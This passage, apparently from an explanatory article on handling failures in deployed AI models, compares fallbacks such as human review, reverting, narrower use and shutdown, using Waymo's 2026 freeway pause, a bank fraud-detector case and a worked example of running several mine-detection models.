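| Human review | Catches errors that reviewers can recognise | Staff time and delays, which grow quickly if reviewers fall behind |
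| An older model | Removes faults that a recent update introduced | Loses the update's improvements and brings back old weaknesses |
| A different model | Helps where the two models fail on different cases | The team has to maintain and test both models |
| Narrower use | Prevents failures in a setting that the team can identify and exclude | Users lose the service in that setting |
| Shutdown | Prevents all the model's own errors | Users lose the whole service, and whatever replaces it may be worse |

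The right response depends on the failure. Reverting to an older version solved OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o, but reverting or declining uncertain cases would not stop the $30 pharmacy payments. Human review can break down when requests rise suddenly, as Waymo found during the San Francisco power cut.

Shutting down a model is safe only if the system does something sensible without it. If the bank turned off its fraud detector and kept approving payments, it would let more fraud through. To avoid that, it would have to stop taking payments or check them all another way.

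For the June attack, the bank could stop relying on the detector for small pharmacy payments and ask cardholders to confirm each one in its app. Suppose there are 5,000 such payments a day, and each request costs the bank $1 in messages and lost sales. If the attack costs $20,000 a day and the requests stop 90% of the fraud, the bank spends $5,000 a day to prevent $18,000 in losses, a net saving of $13,000. It could start on day 5 of the 30-day repair, as soon as it has identified the pattern, and save about $325,000 by the end.

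### Waymo's freeway pause

In November 2026, Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways but continued its service on city streets. This was its second such pause that year, and the full sequence shows why the end of a pause does not reliably indicate when a repair is complete.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Cars enter freeway construction zones, and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
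| June | Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 cars for a software update |
| Late July | Freeway rides begin to return gradually |
| 1 October–6 November | Waymo cars are involved in eight closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more incidents occur |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, one of them for closed freeway lanes |
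| 30 November | The closed-lane recall still has no permanent fix |

*Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026) describes the June recall, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the incident counts. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

Waymo kept most of its service running while it paused freeway driving. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 areas. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) adds that the cars were still providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo also continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which lets it collect data on the conditions its cars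 handle badly.

The pause covers far more than the cases where the model fails. Waymo's cars had trouble recognising or responding to closed lanes, so the company couldn't rely on them to avoid only those lanes. It could reliably exclude freeways because they are on the map. The bank has the same problem, since it can identify small pharmacy payments but not which of them are fraudulent. Both teams have to decide what to pause using information that doesn't depend on the failing model.

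The repair has taken much longer than the first pause. Waymo began restoring freeway rides after about ten weeks, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars kept entering construction zones despite the company's changes. If the May and November incidents reflect the same weakness, the unreliable period had lasted at least 196 days by the end of November.

They don't show that Waymo's models had become outdated. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025, so more freeway driving may have exposed a weakness that was there from the start.

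As with Claude Fable 5, finishing the technical fix may not be enough to restore Waymo's service. Approval could add further delay, since ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that California's restrictions will stay until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action.

Waymo's other November recall concerned officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall. But finishing an update doesn't show that it works. Federal investigators are examining whether an earlier update, from late 2025, failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed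 that update.

Sataua also reports Waymo's calculation that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles through June. Closed freeway lanes make up a tiny part of those miles, so the cars could still have a serious problem there despite the average. If the figure is right, shutting down the whole service could have made passengers less safe by sending them back to human drivers, so narrowing its use was probably better.

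### Using several models

A team could avoid losing a whole service by having another model that doesn't fail in the same way. Rivers reports that both November recalls seem to cover Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 cars, so the company's two generations of driving system apparently didn't provide this protection.

Suppose a navy runs three different mine-detection models, each on a third of its drones. If each update works for 42 days and each repair takes 6 days, any one model is out of action 12.5% of the time. If the models fail independently, all three are out of action together only 0.2% of the time, whereas a fleet sharing a single model would be entirely out of action 12.5% of the time.

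But the navy now has three models to monitor, retrain, test and approve. If the same staff need 18 days for each repair instead of 6, each model is out of action 30% of the time. All three fail together 2.7% of the time, still much less than the 12.5% for a single model. However, the average drone is effective only 70% of the time, down from 88%. Three models are therefore better if the navy mainly needs some of its drones to work at all times, and one model is better if it needs the highest average number of working drones.

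The benefit is smaller if the models share weaknesses, as the language models in the trading experiment did. To find out whether they do, the navy would have to test each new countermeasure against all three, which adds work.

Domino says three contractor teams on AMMO used its shared platform to retrain and deploy models faster. With such a platform, a navy could maintain different models without building a separate delivery system for each. But a shared system can also spread one mistake to every device, as CrowdStrike's did.
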